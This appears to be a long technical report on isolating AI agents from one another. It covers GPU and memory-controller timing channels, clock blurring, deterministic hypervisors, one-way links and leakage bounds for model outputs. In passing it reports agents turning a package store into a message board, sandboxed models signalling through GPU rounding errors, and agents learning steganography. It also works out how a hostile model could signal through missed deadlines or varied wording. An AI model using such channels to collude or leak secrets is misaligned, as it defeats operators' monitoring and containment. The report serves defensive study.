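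Reineke reports that later versions of this method found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Another tool, Scam-V, found a vulnerability linked to speculation in Arm's Cortex-A53. But a processor that passes such tests may still break the contract on an untested program.

Researchers can attempt a proof when a processor's design is open. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023) introduced LeaVe, a tool that checks a processor's circuit description against a contract. LeaVe verified three RISC-V processors (DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex) in several configurations, the hardest of which took less than 25 hours. It is fast partly because it takes the processor's own results as given and checks only what their timing reveals, rather than comparing the processor with a reference model of its instructions.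 For a simple two-stage processor, this reduced the time from 33 hours to less than two.

These proofs assume an attacker who sees when each instruction finishes. Such an attacker can detect many timing leaks but can't examine the cache afterwards. The processors in these proofs are also far simpler than those in servers.

Researchers have begun to verify out-of-order processors, but with smaller designs or weaker guarantees. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) uses a strict contract, under which the software needs to be safe only when run without speculation and the hardware must not add any leaks. According to Reineke, researchers have used this method to verify Sodor-2 and a simple out-of-order processor.

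Another tool, VeloCT, can handle BOOM, a more complex open design. It identifies instructions that are safe to use with secret data, but its guarantee excludes programs that branch or access memory, even when they do so using only public data, and an operating-system kernel must do both. A third method derives a contract from test results and works on CVA6, the core used in the time-protection experiments. That contract may miss a leak because the tests cover only a finite number of runs.

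Useful open processors will probably have contracts before the commercial ones that most operators rent. Reineke says that complex commercial cores will require better algorithms, and that even their manufacturers probably can't use current methods on them because of that complexity. He suggests designing processors to satisfy a contract from the start, which may be easier than proving afterwards that they do.

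Manufacturers have made a few narrower promises. Arm and Intel offer modes in which the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process, and RISC-V has similar extensions. But these promises don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke describes turning them into precise contracts as an open problem. Until someone writes such a contract and checks a server processor against it, a kernel proof on that processor will depend on an assumption that attackers have repeatedly shown to be false.

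## Does a kernel proof cover GPUs and inference servers?

No, the seL4 and Nitro proofs cover code on the host processor, but a large model does most of its computing on graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel proof can help confine the sandbox where an agent's commands run, but it proves very little about the machine that runs the model.

### The machine a large model runs on

A user's prompt goes first to an inference server, a program that collects requests from many users and runs the model on them in batches. The server runs on an ordinary processor, called the host. A driver, the software that controls a device, passes the server's instructions to one or more GPUs, each with its own memory, caches and schedulers. Data travels between the host and the GPUs over a connection called PCIe, and some machines also link the GPUs directly.

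Such machines usually run Linux. If one ran seL4 instead, the confidentiality proof would apply as follows:

| Part | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Kernel on the host processor | Yes, on one core in a verified configuration |
| GPU driver | No, and the operator has to trust it if the GPU can access host memory directly |
| IOMMU (hardware that limits which memory a device can reach) | No |
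| The GPU's memory, caches and schedulers | No |
| PCIe and the links between GPUs | No |
| Inference server | Only as a single program |

The last row matters most for coordination. The theorem separates domains, but the server handles every user's requests inside one domain. Giving each agent's sandbox its own domain doesn't solve this, because if two sandboxes may both exchange messages with the server, the policy lets information flow between them through it. The theorem rules out only flows that the policy forbids. The operator would need a separate proof that the server keeps its users apart.

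In November 2026, researchers showed that two sandboxed models on one inference server could exchange information, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors*.

### Devices that write memory directly

A kernel keeps programs out of each other's memory by controlling the tables the processor uses to translate addresses. A GPU using direct memory access (DMA) copies data to and from host memory without using those tables.

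Suppose an attacker takes over the GPU driver and tells the GPU to copy a result into a page that belongs to another domain. The GPU writes the data without running any kernel code, so no check in the kernel can stop it. The page might hold the kernel's own tables. The proof's assumption about what can change memory would then be false.

The seL4 proof assumes this problem does not occur, and so do designs that build on it, such as *HYDRA* (2017), which lets a remote party check what software a device is running. *safeL4* (2026), a microkernel design that uses the Rust programming language for isolation, still trusts devices with DMA and their drivers. For an AI machine, this means trusting the GPU and a driver far larger than seL4.

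The usual remedy is an IOMMU, which translates the addresses a device uses and blocks access to any page the device isn't allowed to reach. According to *safeL4*, a correctly configured IOMMU would remove devices and their drivers from that system's trusted computing base. But an IOMMU doesn't control how long other devices have to wait for memory, and its own activity can carry a signal.

### Separate GPUs that share host memory

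Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found a timing channel between programs on physically separate GPUs. The GPUs had no direct link, and on the machine where the researchers studied the cause, each had its own IOMMU. But their traffic to host memory went through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles access to that memory.

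The receiver timed how long its GPU took to read its own buffer in host memory. These reads slowed down when a program on the other GPU wrote to host memory. The receiver needed no special privileges, and the signal crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts.

The delay to the receiver's reads depended more on how many memory pages the sender wrote to than on how much data it wrote. At 4 gigabytes per second, writes spread over a large region delayed the reads by a median of 80 nanoseconds. Writes at the same rate to a small region caused no such delay.

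The likely reason is that an IOMMU caches only a limited number of address translations. When a program uses more pages than the cache covers, the IOMMU looks up the rest in tables in host memory, and those lookups compete with the receiver's reads. The delay disappeared when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. This is good evidence that the channel depends on the IOMMU, though they didn't observe the lookups directly and could run this test on only one of their three machines. An operator can't sensibly close the channel by turning the IOMMU off, because the IOMMU also keeps each GPU out of other programs' memory.

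They then built a covert channel with a cooperating sender, on a server with two processor sockets. A message of 512 random bits arrived without errors at 20 bits per second, although repeat tests at that speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. The error rate was 0.5% in a test at 50 bits per second and about 9% in one at 100. If the errors were independent, the channel's capacity works out to about 48 bits per second for the first of these tests and 56 for the second, so doubling the speed added only about 8 bits per second. At 20 bits per second, a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to leak.

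Using separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal. A program on the same controller added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845, while a program on the other controller added only 0.3. The result comes from 40 pairs of measurements per condition, with no attempt to send a message between controllers, so it doesn't rule out a much slower channel. This defence also limits how the operator can use the machine, because a server with two controllers can keep only two mutually distrusting groups apart.

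In another defence, a program accesses the same large amount of host memory whatever it is doing. With 256 MiB of padding, an attacker could do no better than chance at telling which of two workloads was running. But the program has to do the padding itself, so this defence only helps a program that is trying not to leak information.

Song and colleagues could also use the same delays as a side channel to estimate how long a language model's answers were and, for some models, whether it had refused a request. The length estimates were very accurate when the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended, but the attack failed on about a third of new runs. It also required the model to write steadily to host memory. A more typical set-up using the open-source inference server vLLM showed no detectable leak in four tests, possibly because it wrote in short bursts.

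That negative result has little bearing on a willing sender that can run its own code on a GPU, because such a sender can write as steadily as it likes. An agent whose sandbox has only an ordinary processor has less control, but it may still be able to communicate with a program on a GPU. In one test, a program on the host processor slowed the GPU's reads by up to 210 nanoseconds once the program used more memory than the processor's last-level cache could hold. In another, a program on the processor detected activity on a GPU. Song and colleagues didn't build a covert channel between a processor and a GPU, but these tests suggest that one is possible.

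### Programs that share one GPU

Channels inside a single GPU can be about a million times faster. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) measured two such channels on three generations of NVIDIA hardware.

An NVIDIA GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with a unit that handles its memory instructions. To read data from the SM's cache, this unit first checks whether the data is there (a tag lookup), then reads it from one of 32 memory banks. Han and Talbot timed individual instructions and found that the unit performs tag lookups for only one instruction at a time and bank accesses for at most two. A program that keeps either step busy therefore delays other programs on the same SM.

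Each stage provides a covert channel. The table shows the combined rate with one sender and one receiver on every SM, at an error rate below 1%.

| GPU | Number of SMs | Tag-lookup channel | Bank-access channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | 20.0 Mb/s | 11.4 Mb/s |
| A100 | 108 | 27.0 Mb/s | 18.0 Mb/s |
| H100 | 132 | 44.0 Mb/s | 29.3 Mb/s |

The increase comes partly from the number of SMs and partly from how fast each one can signal. Dividing the tag-lookup rates by the number of SMs gives 250 kilobits per second per SM on both the V100 and the A100, and 333 on the H100. At 44 megabits per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about two days to leak.

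These rates require the sender and receiver to run at the same time on the same SMs. Han and Talbot arranged this with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets programs from different processes share a GPU. An operator can avoid these two channels by never using MPS for programs that must be isolated from each other. NVIDIA also offers Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU and gives each tenant its own SMs. Han and Talbot state that MIG stops a related attack, in which one program slows another's matrix multiplication by hundreds of times. MIG should also stop the two covert channels, since both are inside an SM, but Han and Talbot don't report testing this.

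MIG doesn't rule out other channels. Song and colleagues cite a side-channel attack on how MIG divides the GPU's cache. Giving each tenant a whole GPU is safer, but the memory-controller channel shows that this isn't complete isolation either.

### What has been verified on GPUs

GPU programmers use "kernel" to mean a program that runs on a GPU, such as one that multiplies matrices. A "verified GPU kernel" is therefore a program with a proof about its own behaviour, not an operating system kernel that separates users.

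Two works from November 2026 are about kernels in this sense. *SentryWard* covers verifying a type of GPU program whose threads specialise in different tasks. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* describes PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language for GPU programs, in the proof assistant Lean. This work is useful for making sure that a model's calculations are right, but a correct matrix multiplication can still slow down another program on the same SM.

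Nobody seems to have published a proof that a GPU's driver and hardware isolate its users from one another, or a version of time protection for GPUs, although lesser-known work may exist. For time protection, a GPU would have to provide the same controls as a processor, and its manufacturer would have to give the same guarantee that they are complete. NVIDIA's public documentation is probably far from enough, since Han and Talbot had to work out by experiment how the H100 assigns data to its tag-lookup units.

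### Why users of an inference server affect each other

Even without a clock, a user of an inference server may be able to see the effects of other users' requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt can produce different outputs depending on how many other requests are in the batch. The batch size changes how the GPU splits up long sums, and because computers round numbers as they add, a different split can give a slightly different result.

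If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. GPUs keep many more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

The AI company Thinking Machines considers varying load the main reason that nearly all inference services give inconsistent outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025). It says services running on processors other than GPUs have the same problem. A server like this fails the purge test for noninterference, because deleting one user's requests can change what another user receives.

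The remedy, called batch invariance, is to do each request's sums in a fixed order, whatever else is in the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta setting for this in the version of vLLM that runs on Ascend processors. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, examines a case where vLLM's batch invariance failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs. An operator who relies on batch invariance should therefore test it on their own hardware.

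Caching can also make one user's response time depend on another user's prompt. When prompts begin with the same text, the server can save its intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them, so the next answer starts sooner. A user who measures the delay can then learn whether somebody else recently sent the same opening. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists this as a potential vulnerability in vLLM.

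vLLM's *prefix caching* describes an optional defence called a salt, a value the server combines with the text when it labels saved work. Only requests with the same salt can reuse that work, which the documentation presents as a way to keep users' prompts private from each other. If models might cooperate, the operator's own software has to choose the salt, because two models that could set it themselves might pick the same one.

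Tom's Hardware reports that both settings are off by default and can reduce performance. They also leave some timing effects in place. With batch invariance, a busy server still takes longer to answer, and salting doesn't stop users from competing for GPU time.

A stronger option is to run models that must not communicate on separate copies of the inference server. This is especially sensible when one model monitors another, since the monitor is useless if the two cooperate. The copies should also be on separate machines if possible, because two copies on one machine may share a GPU or a memory controller.

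### Airlock's boundary around the agent

Another approach is to assume that an agent can take over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, and so to put the security checks outside it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all the agent's file and network access. Both are confidential virtual machines, which means the processor and its firmware keep their memory private even from the host's operating system.

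The second machine checks every request against a policy that the user sets, and logs what it allows. It also holds the real passwords and access keys, which are much harder for the agent to leak because they never enter the agent's machine. The agent gets fake ones, and the second machine replaces them with the real ones only in requests to approved destinations.

Airlock doesn't come with a proof like seL4's. Abdollahi and colleagues trust the hardware, the firmware, and everything in the second machine, including its Linux kernel, which is a far larger trusted computing base than seL4. But they assume less about the rest of the system. The host may be malicious and may even cooperate with the agent.

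Airlock's developers acknowledge that some covert channels remain. Airlock removes the memory that the agent's machine would normally share with the host and blocks its direct calls to the host. But the agent's machine still has to contact the host to use certain device settings, and an agent could hide data in the values it sends or in their timing. It could also leak data through caches or competition for other shared hardware. A verified kernel with time protection could address some of these hardware channels, so it could complement Airlock.

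Airlock also doesn't cover misuse of services that the policy allows, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

The evidence about slowdown is preliminary because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available. Abdollahi and colleagues approximated those features on a small development board. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each, and the average time rose about 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Most of the total time was spent waiting for the model, so the percentage increase in local processing time was larger, at 33%.

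The model in these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers, so Airlock's boundary contained the agent's tools and files but no GPU or inference server. Abdollahi and colleagues mention a related design, AgenTEE, that puts the inference software in its own confidential virtual machine, but they note that it doesn't address malicious agents.

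## What can be done on hardware without time protection?

A timing channel needs hardware that two programs share, a sender that can affect that hardware, and a receiver with a clock. Time protection addresses the sharing, but most processors lack some of the controls it needs. An operator with ordinary servers can instead put the programs on separate machines, take away the receiver's clock, or reduce the sender's influence over the events the receiver sees.

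### Separate machines

Two agents on different machines share no caches, predictors or memory bus. The operator doesn't need to know how these parts work, and the separation also blocks undiscovered channels inside the processor.

Separate machines usually still share a network and storage. Separate processors would not have closed OpenAI's storage-device channel or stopped the July message board, which the agents reached over the network. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems* (Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, 1997) calls physical isolation of two networks a simple solution, because it stops all data from passing, including unauthorised data. However, people usually want some data to pass.

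Machines with no network connection can still share power and cooling. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University made two desktop computers, up to 40 centimetres apart, exchange 1 to 8 bits per hour through heat. One computer warmed up by running a heavy workload, and the other read its own temperature sensors. At 8 bits per hour (about 0.002 bits per second), a 256-bit key would take 32 hours to leak, but a one-bit signal to another model would take less than eight minutes. The group also sent about 1,000 bits per second over a computer's power cable and 10 bits per second through a building's electrical panel. Those channels are less of a worry here because somebody has to attach a probe to the wiring.

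The main drawback of giving each sandbox its own server is idle hardware. If a server could run 12 sandboxes, most of it goes unused. But an operator only has to separate agents that must not communicate. If 600 agents write code and 600 others review it, the operator can fill one set of servers with writers and another with reviewers, leaving almost nothing idle. Grouping agents doesn't help when every agent must be isolated from every other, as OpenAI intended in its ExploitGym evaluation.

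### Blurring the clock

Hu (1992) describes fuzzy time, a set of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. Digital Equipment Corporation built it into the VAX security kernel, which ran virtual machines on the company's VAX computers.

The main target was the memory-bus channel. In the version Gray describes in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, the sender floods the bus with requests for a millisecond to send a 1 or stays quiet for a millisecond to send a 0. The receiver takes one reading per millisecond, so the channel carries 1,000 bits per second.

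With fuzzy time, the kernel holds back timer interrupts, completed disk requests and anything else that could act as a clock, then delivers them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random schedule, so the sender doesn't know when the receiver's readings start and end.

Hu reported that the bus channel fell below 10 bits per second. Gray points out that this was the speed of an attack written by the kernel's developers, so it is only a lower bound on the channel's capacity. Gray tried to calculate the capacity but couldn't, because the sender has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of signals in just a tenth of a second, and the calculation has to find the best way of choosing among them. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second in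 a model with the same average tick, and suggested redesigning the scheduler to reduce or close such channels.

A coarse clock slows a channel but doesn't close it, because the receiver can measure over a longer period. Suppose the receiver completes 100 requests per millisecond on a quiet bus and 80 on a busy one. A count from a single tick is of little use because the tick's length is unknown. But the VAX kernel also gave programs the time of day, rounded to a tenth of a second. Over two seconds, rounding makes the measured time wrong by at most 5%, while a busy bus reduces the count by 20%. The sender can therefore send one bit every two seconds, or a 256-bit key in under nine minutes.

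Fuzzy time used only 5–6% of the processor's time on benchmarks that ran several programs at once, but Gray notes that this figure doesn't include slower responses. A disk request waits for one tick on its way out and another on its way back. The kernel also needed so many random numbers that its designers settled for lower-quality ones, and an attacker who could predict them would recover much of the clock's precision.

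Gray's alternative was a bus that switches at random between secure and insecure modes. An engineer can calculate how much speed to give up to limit the channel to a given capacity, and can close it completely. This would be useful for the memory bus, which time protection leaves open, but it needs new hardware. Proctor and Neumann argued in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) that many applications shouldn't tolerate even a slow covert channel, and called for fundamental changes in the design of such systems.

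Blurring the kernel's clocks is even less effective on a modern machine, because a program can build its own. Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds*, describe the standard trick, in which one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the others) repeatedly adds 1 to a counter while another reads the counter before and after the event being timed. They also tried removing precise timers from Linux, which reduced the Apache web server's throughput by about 20% and would not have stopped the counter trick.

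### Programs that can't tell the time

If a program's results depend only on its inputs, they can't depend on how long anything took. Aviram and colleagues proposed a cloud that enforces this for jobs submitted with all their inputs. Other customers' programs can slow a job but can't change its result. Only the job's total running time leaks to the outside, and the provider can limit that leak by returning results on a fixed schedule.

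The counter trick works because two threads race, so the Determinator system removes the races. Each thread gets a private copy of memory, and the kernel merges the changes only at fixed points in the program. If one thread runs *x* := *y* while another runs *y* := *x*, the two values always swap, whichever thread is faster. A program also can't check which of its threads finished first.

On a 12-core machine, the prototype ran jobs whose threads rarely exchanged data about as fast as Linux did, and it ran a password cracker more than twice as fast. Jobs whose threads exchanged data often were slower than on Linux. The prototype had no networking or permanent storage, and couldn't run existing operating systems.

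An AI agent's commands might suit this design fairly well. Running a test suite, for example, takes a set of files and returns some text. The model reads the text but doesn't directly perceive how long the command took, unless the operator's software adds a timestamp. But agents also install packages, start servers and browse, and these tasks are much harder to turn into isolated jobs.

*Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) extended the idea by labelling files and messages with the timing information they might carry, and using queues to control when that information gets out. In *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), Wu and Ford built a hypervisor that runs unmodified operating systems this way. Inside a virtual machine, the clock counts instructions instead of seconds. The hypervisor runs a fixed number of instructions, collects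 all the output, and releases it at the next scheduled moment.

Suppose those moments are 100 milliseconds apart. Whether the instructions take 60 or 90 milliseconds, the output leaves at the same time. If they take 110, it leaves one interval later, and an observer learns one bit. The leak therefore can't exceed 10 bits per second, or 1,000 with 1-millisecond intervals. This limit covers all the timing channels at once, which measuring channels individually can't do.

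Wu and Ford doubt that a practical attack would get near the limit, except perhaps with help from hostile code inside the victim. An untrusted model is such code, and it could deliberately run late or slow a neighbouring virtual machine enough to make it miss its deadline. At 10 bits per second, leaking a 256-bit key takes 26 seconds. The operator can reduce the leak by giving each virtual machine so few instructions per interval that it always finishes on time, but this wastes much of the processor's capacity.

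Longer intervals leak less but slow down disk and network access, because each request is delayed by two or three intervals, or 200 to 300 milliseconds in this example. Shorter intervals add work for the hypervisor. Intel processors can't stop after an exact number of instructions, so Deterland stops them up to 250 instructions early and steps through the rest one by one. This work alone added 30% overhead with 1-millisecond intervals and 5% with 100-millisecond intervals.

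### Outvoting the sender

*Mitigating Access-Driven Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch* (Li, Gao and Reiter, 2013) presents StopWatch, which also replaces the real clock with one based on a program's own progress. Its main idea is to run three copies of each virtual machine on different hosts, arranged so that no two virtual machines share more than one host. When a network packet arrives, each host proposes a delivery time, and all three copies receive the packet at the median of the three times.

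If the hosts propose 10, 11 and 12 milliseconds, the packet arrives at the median, 11. If a sender slows the first host so that it proposes 30, the median becomes 12, and the receiver sees a change of 1 millisecond instead of 20. Using the median therefore weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. In a test with real network traffic, an attacker needed about ten times as many observations to detect a busy neighbour.

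Li and colleagues designed this for side channels, but they also consider attackers that cooperate. A helper could overload one of the receiver's hosts so that its proposed time is always the latest. The middle value would then be the later of the other two, so a sender on either of those hosts would have more influence. They think this would be difficult because the attackers can't easily tell which machines they share, and they suggest running five copies of the receiver instead of three if an operator is still worried. An operator who runs hundreds of copies of one model should probably worry, since any of them might act as a helper.

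File downloads of 100 kilobytes or more took up to 2.8 times as long with StopWatch, and computing tasks took up to 2.3 times as long. StopWatch also uses three times the hardware because it runs three copies of each virtual machine, but it can still need fewer servers than giving each sandbox its own. On 99 servers with room for 12 virtual machines each, StopWatch can run 396 different virtual machines, compared with 99 if each has its own server and 1,188 with no protection.

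Deterland and StopWatch are both poorly suited to network services, because the hypervisor must delay each outside event to hide when it happened. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, sets its sending rate by measuring delays, and most of its methods for doing this were "basically unusable" in Deterland. In StopWatch, most of the extra download time came from delaying the client's acknowledgements. Downloads over a protocol without acknowledgements were about as fast as on an unprotected machine.

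Multithreaded programs are a problem because their threads can act as clocks. Deterland and StopWatch avoid this by giving each virtual machine only one processor. GPU work is harder still because a GPU runs thousands of threads on a schedule that the hypervisor doesn't control. Deterland also bans direct access to devices because they could serve as clocks. Batch invariance makes a GPU's outputs repeatable, but it doesn't stop a hostile GPU program from measuring time.

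### Sending data one way

An operator who wants to keep secrets in, rather than keep two agents apart, can make the link to the sandbox inbound-only. A hardware data diode carries signals in only one direction, for example through an optical fibre with a transmitter outside the sandbox and a receiver inside, so no program in the sandbox could send anything back over it.

Kang and Moskowitz, in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, start from the point that communication without acknowledgements is unreliable. The sender can't tell whether a message arrived, or whether the receiver has run out of room. It can make a loss unlikely by transmitting everything several times, slowly and with error correction. But to know that nothing was lost, it needs a signal from the receiver, and the receiver can choose when to send it.

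For example, suppose a program on the secret (high) side can acknowledge each message after 1 or 2 milliseconds. In 4 milliseconds it can produce five patterns: 1-1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1 and 2-2. The number of patterns for *t* milliseconds is the sum of the numbers for *t* − 1 and *t* − 2, so it grows by a factor of about 1.618 each millisecond. The channel's capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per millisecond (690 bits per second).

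Acknowledging messages at fixed intervals would close this channel, but the interval would have to be long enough for high's slowest possible response. The Pump, developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, is a compromise. It stores each message from low and passes it on when high is ready. It acknowledges the message to low after a random delay whose average follows high's recent response times. Low therefore slows down when high does, which keeps the Pump's storage from filling up.

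If the Pump averages the last 50 responses, delaying one of them by a millisecond moves the average by only 0.02 milliseconds, which the random delay easily hides. High can still signal by staying slow for hundreds of messages. In *The Pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck therefore describe the aim as minimising the covert channel without hurting speed or reliability.

An AI sandbox may not need this compromise. Its tasks and documents are usually small enough to send several times through a diode, or to copy in before the model starts, as OpenAI did with its offline world. The Pump makes more sense for a continuous stream of data in which every message matters. Neither device controls what information leaves when the operator collects the model's work.

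### Choosing for two agents

Suppose an operator has a 16-core server and two coding agents that must not communicate. Each can use up to eight cores, and neither needs a GPU. The operator could buy a second server, give each agent eight cores and its own part of the last-level cache, or run both under a hypervisor like Deterland with 100-millisecond intervals.

| Option | Remaining hardware and timing channels | Cost |
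|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hosts | Shared network and storage, power, heat | A second server, with half of each idle |
| Partitioned cores | Memory bus, power, heat | Less cache for each agent |
| Deterministic execution | At most 10 bits per second from missed deadlines | One core per agent, and 200–300 milliseconds for each disk or network request |

Partitioning cores adds the least overhead but gives the weakest protection. A covert channel through the old VAX bus carried 1,000 bits per second, and one through a modern bus is probably much faster. Deterministic execution puts a known limit on leakage, but a job that would keep eight cores busy could take eight times as long on one. It also relies on a research prototype whose additions to the CertiKOS hypervisor nobody has verified.

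For two agents, a second server is the best choice, especially if one agent reviews the other's work. It needs no new software, and the operator can fill each server's idle cores with programs that are allowed to communicate with the agent on that server. The operator still has to give each server its own package store and storage; otherwise the agents can leave each other messages in the shared ones.

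## How much can leak through outputs the model is allowed to send?

A model can leak at most log₂ *n* bits through its permitted outputs, where *n* is the number of outputs a receiver could tell apart. The limit is 1 bit for one yes/no answer sent at a fixed time, and thousands of bits for a page of free text, which is enough for several encryption keys. Closing every hardware channel doesn't lower this limit, because the operator wants the model to send answers.

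### Why a useful model breaks noninterference

Suppose a model reads a company's order records, and a customer outside the sandbox asks whether a parcel has shipped. The parcel is marked as shipped in one run but not in another. Noninterference requires the customer to see the same reply in both runs, so the model could satisfy it only if its reply didn't depend on the record.

The policy therefore has to permit declassification, a deliberate, authorised release of information that depends on secrets. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, ask whether an attacker could exploit the release mechanism to extract more than the designers intended. A policy can restrict what information is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when.

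A kernel can enforce an intransitive policy that makes the model send everything through one filter, but it can't judge what the model's words encode. "Your parcel left on Tuesday" and "We sent your parcel on Tuesday" are both true, and a model could choose between them to reveal one bit about another customer. Lampson's service could do the same by varying the amount on its bill.

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for AI agents that divides the work between a kernel and a separate gateway. The kernel isolates programs, schedules them and records what is running. They warn that an agent with permission to read internal data, summarise it and write a report could still leak secrets through those steps. The gateway therefore accepts only structured messages, pads them to hide their size and controls when they leave. This should reduce how fast covert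 channels can leak information, but it doesn't eliminate them.

### Measuring a leak

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much information a system reveals. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith describes it as a way to relax noninterference to allow small leaks that are necessary in practice. He also argues that mutual information, the usual measure, can make a dangerous leak look safe.

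For example, suppose a program holds a random 256-bit key. It prints the key if the key is a multiple of 8 and prints nothing otherwise. The attacker gets the whole key one time in eight, even though the program reveals only about 32 bits on average and leaves 224 bits of uncertainty.

Smith's alternative is based on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives the definitions:

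*H*(*X*) = −log₂ max *p*(*x*)

*H*(*X*|*Y*) = −log₂ Σ *p*(*y*) max *p*(*x*|*y*)

Here *X* is the secret and *Y* is the output. *H*(*X*) is the secret's min-entropy, which depends only on the chance that the best guess is right. If the secret has eight equally likely values, that chance is 1/8 and the min-entropy is 3 bits. The sum in the second formula is the attacker's average chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output.

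The min-entropy leakage is *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), so a leak of 1 bit doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. In the key example, the chance rises from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to about 1/8, a leak of about 253 bits.

The limit of log₂ *n* follows from these definitions. For any output *y*, *p*(*y*) max *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability that *y* appears and the attacker's best guess is right. This can't exceed max *p*(*x*), the probability of the most likely secret. Adding these probabilities over all *n* outputs gives at most *n* max *p*(*x*), so seeing the output multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret by no more than *n*.

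This argument doesn't depend on how the model chooses its output, so it holds even if the model uses the best possible code. The leak also can't exceed the secret's min-entropy, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, in one set of examples in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016).

The bounding problem, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) calls it, is to determine whether a system's leakage stays below a chosen limit. If a deterministic program supposedly has at most *n* possible outputs for a fixed public input, *n* + 1 runs with that input that all give different outputs disprove the claim. Noninterference is the case where *n* is 1, so two runs can disprove it.

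### From a yes/no answer to free text

If a model can send its yes/no answer at either of two times, it has four possible outputs ("yes" now, "yes" later, "no" now or "no" later) and can leak up to 2 bits. That is enough to identify which of four patients has an illness. The table shows how quickly this limit grows.

| What the receiver can observe | Distinguishable outputs | Maximum leak |
|---|---|---|
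| Yes or no at a fixed time | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes or no at either of two times | 4 | 2 bits |
| The same, but the model may also stay silent | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Yes or no in any of 1,000 milliseconds | 2,000 | 11 bits |
| A form with 4 statuses, 8 categories and a number from 0 to 99, at a fixed time | 3,200 | 11.6 bits |
| A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, at a fixed time | 100,000²⁰⁰ | 3,322 bits |

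Each of these limits applies to a single answer. If a customer can ask 256 yes/no questions, the answers could reveal a 256-bit key, so the operator has to add up the limits for all the answers a receiver might see. The sum is easy to calculate but may overstate the leak, since several answers can reveal the same information. The time needed to calculate the exact leak grows exponentially with the number of channels, according to *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*.

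The figure of 3,322 bits for free text is also too high for a reply that has to look normal, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. But a model that can freely choose between two natural wordings in each of 20 sentences can still hide 20 bits in a reply, which is enough to leak a 256-bit key in 13 replies.

Steganography is hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that AI agents can learn through repeated interaction to pass secret information in ordinary messages. Statistical detectors may catch some hidden messages, but an operator who wants a firm limit on how much can leak has to reduce the number of possible outputs. Having the model fill in a fixed form does this well if the job allows it.

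### Putting answers on a schedule

Timing is easier to limit than wording, because an operator can delay an answer without changing its wording. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a "timing mitigator" that delays a system's outputs to fit a schedule. It can be used without knowing how the system works, which is helpful when the system is an AI model.

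As in Deterland, an output that is ready early waits for its scheduled time. If an output is late, the observer can see that the mitigator's prediction was wrong, and the mitigator switches to a new schedule. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) adapts this to systems that answer requests. One of its schedules doubles the predicted time after every wrong prediction.

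Suppose the mitigator starts by predicting that each answer will take 1 second, and the model takes 3 seconds to answer the fourth question. The model misses the 1-second prediction and then the 2-second one, so the mitigator moves to 4 seconds. It holds every later answer for 4 seconds, even if the answer is ready immediately.

A hostile model can miss on purpose and leak information through its choice of which question to miss on. With 1,000 questions, each miss can leak about 10 bits. Each miss also doubles the delay, so if the operator cancels any answer that takes more than 300 seconds, the model can miss at most nine times.

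If the mitigator treats all requests alike, the bound that Zhang and colleagues derive simplifies to:

leakage ≤ log₂(*M* + 1) × (log₂(*T* + 1) + 1)

*M* is the number of requests and *T* is the longest time an answer may take, in multiples of the initial prediction. With a 300-second limit, the bound is 92 bits for 1,000 requests and only 184 bits for a million. Without the mitigator, a receiver who could distinguish 1,000 possible arrival times for each answer could get nearly 10,000 bits from 1,000 answers.

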